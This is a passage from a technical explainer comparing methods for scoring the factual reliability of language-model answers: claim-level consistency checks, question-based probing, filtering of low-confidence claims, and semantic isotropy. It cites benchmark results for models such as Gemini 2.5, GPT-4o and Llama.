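But these tests probably overstate how well a claim's absence from the model's other answers predicts that the claim is false. The labels come from comparing each claim with a Wikipedia article, so a true detail missing from the article may be marked false, and the model's other answers are likely to omit it too. Jiang and colleagues excluded subjects with short articles partly to reduce such errors.

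The usefulness of a claim's absence from other samples should also depend on the prompt. Most biographies of a person cover the same basic facts, but the science and geography prompts asked only for some facts about a topic, so two good answers might have little in common. The best AUROC was 0.67 to 0.72 on those topics and 0.73 to 0.80 on biographies, which fits this explanation.

A more direct way to deal with absence is to turn the claim into a question and ask the model that question several times. If the claim is that someone was born in Lyon, the model has to name a birthplace each time. This did poorly in the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, with AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.65. One problem is that small claims often make bad questions. For the claim that the comedian Katherine Ryan was an actor, "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, while "Was Katherine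 Ryan an actor?" gives the answer away. The method also needs many extra generations, about 175 for an answer with 25 claims, with one question per claim and six answers to each question.

### What is lost by deleting rare claims

A system can use claim scores to edit an answer by deleting the claims with low confidence and having a language model write a new text from the rest. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of true claims rose from 72% to about 90%.

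More than half of the claims the system deleted to achieve this gain were true. Of every 100 claims, about 72 were true and 28 false. The system kept 50, of which about 45 were true, so it deleted about 27 true claims and 23 false ones. The deleted true claims are mostly the less common ones, so a filtered biography will tend to keep the basic facts and lose the more interesting details.

Jiang and colleagues recover some of these losses by collecting claims from several answers before filtering. This gives more true claims for a fuller text, but the highest accuracy they could reach was lower than when they filtered a single answer. When the threshold was set so that 95% of the remaining claims were true, filtering these combined claims by closeness kept 70% more true claims than the best of the other methods.

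Bouchard and colleagues warn that a filtered text can also seem more trustworthy than it is, because readers no longer see the doubtful claims. Their software therefore reports the original answer and the score of every claim, including the deleted ones. Where rare details matter, marking uncertain claims may be better than deleting them. The scores shouldn't be presented as probabilities without calibration, because their expected calibration error was rarely below 0.1.

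### Claim scores against whole-answer scores

Averaging the claim scores gives a score for the whole answer, which we can compare with scores computed without splitting the answer into claims. Bouchard and colleagues measured how strongly each kind of score correlates with the share of an answer's claims that are true. The table shows the results for biographies.

| Model | Average claim entailment | BERTScore between whole answers | Semantic entropy |
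|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

Splitting the answers clearly helped for three models but hardly at all for the two GPT models. The correlations were generally weaker on the science and geography topics, where a whole-answer score based on non-contradiction did best for GPT-4o mini. Scoring an answer by its least supported claim instead of the average lowered the correlations by 0.10 to 0.17, so one doubtful claim is weak evidence about the rest of the answer.

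Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2025), in *Embedding Trust*, argue that we can predict how accurate a model will be on a topic without splitting the answers at all. Their score, semantic isotropy, measures how evenly the embeddings of the answers spread out in different directions. They put the cosine similarities of all N answers in a table, divide it by N, and calculate its eigenvalues λ_i, which add up to 1. The score is

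−Σ λ_i ln λ_i / ln N,

which is 0 if all the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are all at right angles. For the running batch of six "Paris", three "Lyon" and one "Marseille", with different cities at right angles, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the score is 0.39. This is the entropy of 1.3 bits divided by its maximum of 3.3.

Semantic isotropy is therefore a question-level score. It doesn't show which answer in the batch is unusual, let alone which claim is false.

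Bhardwaj and colleagues tested it on answers of about 500 words. The table shows R², the share of variation in average accuracy across topics that each score explains in a linear fit. The first number in each pair is for isotropy with the Nomic v1 encoder, and the second is for a claim-based score.

| Model (isotropy / claims) | Biographies | TriviaQA topics | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.24 / 0.05 |
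| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.27 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.23 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.14 / 0.10 | not tested |

Isotropy has the best results throughout this table, but the comparison favours it in two ways. First, the target is the average accuracy of all the answers on a topic, which is what a question-level score should predict. Second, the claim-based score uses contrasted entailment, which did worse than plain entailment in Bouchard and colleagues' tests.

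The results also depend on the encoder. Bhardwaj and colleagues write that even their least effective encoder improves on the claim-based score, but their full results include exceptions. For GPT-4.1 Mini on TriviaQA topics, only three of the 13 encoders did better than the claim-based score, and six had an R² of 0.00. The researchers attribute the weak results for this model to its uniform style, which keeps the embeddings close together even when the facts are wrong.

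The strongest argument for isotropy is its speed. Scoring 20 answers took 1.8 seconds, compared with about 300 seconds for the claim-based score. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest using isotropy first and checking individual claims only for topics where the answers are widely spread. This approach would still miss a false claim that every answer repeats.
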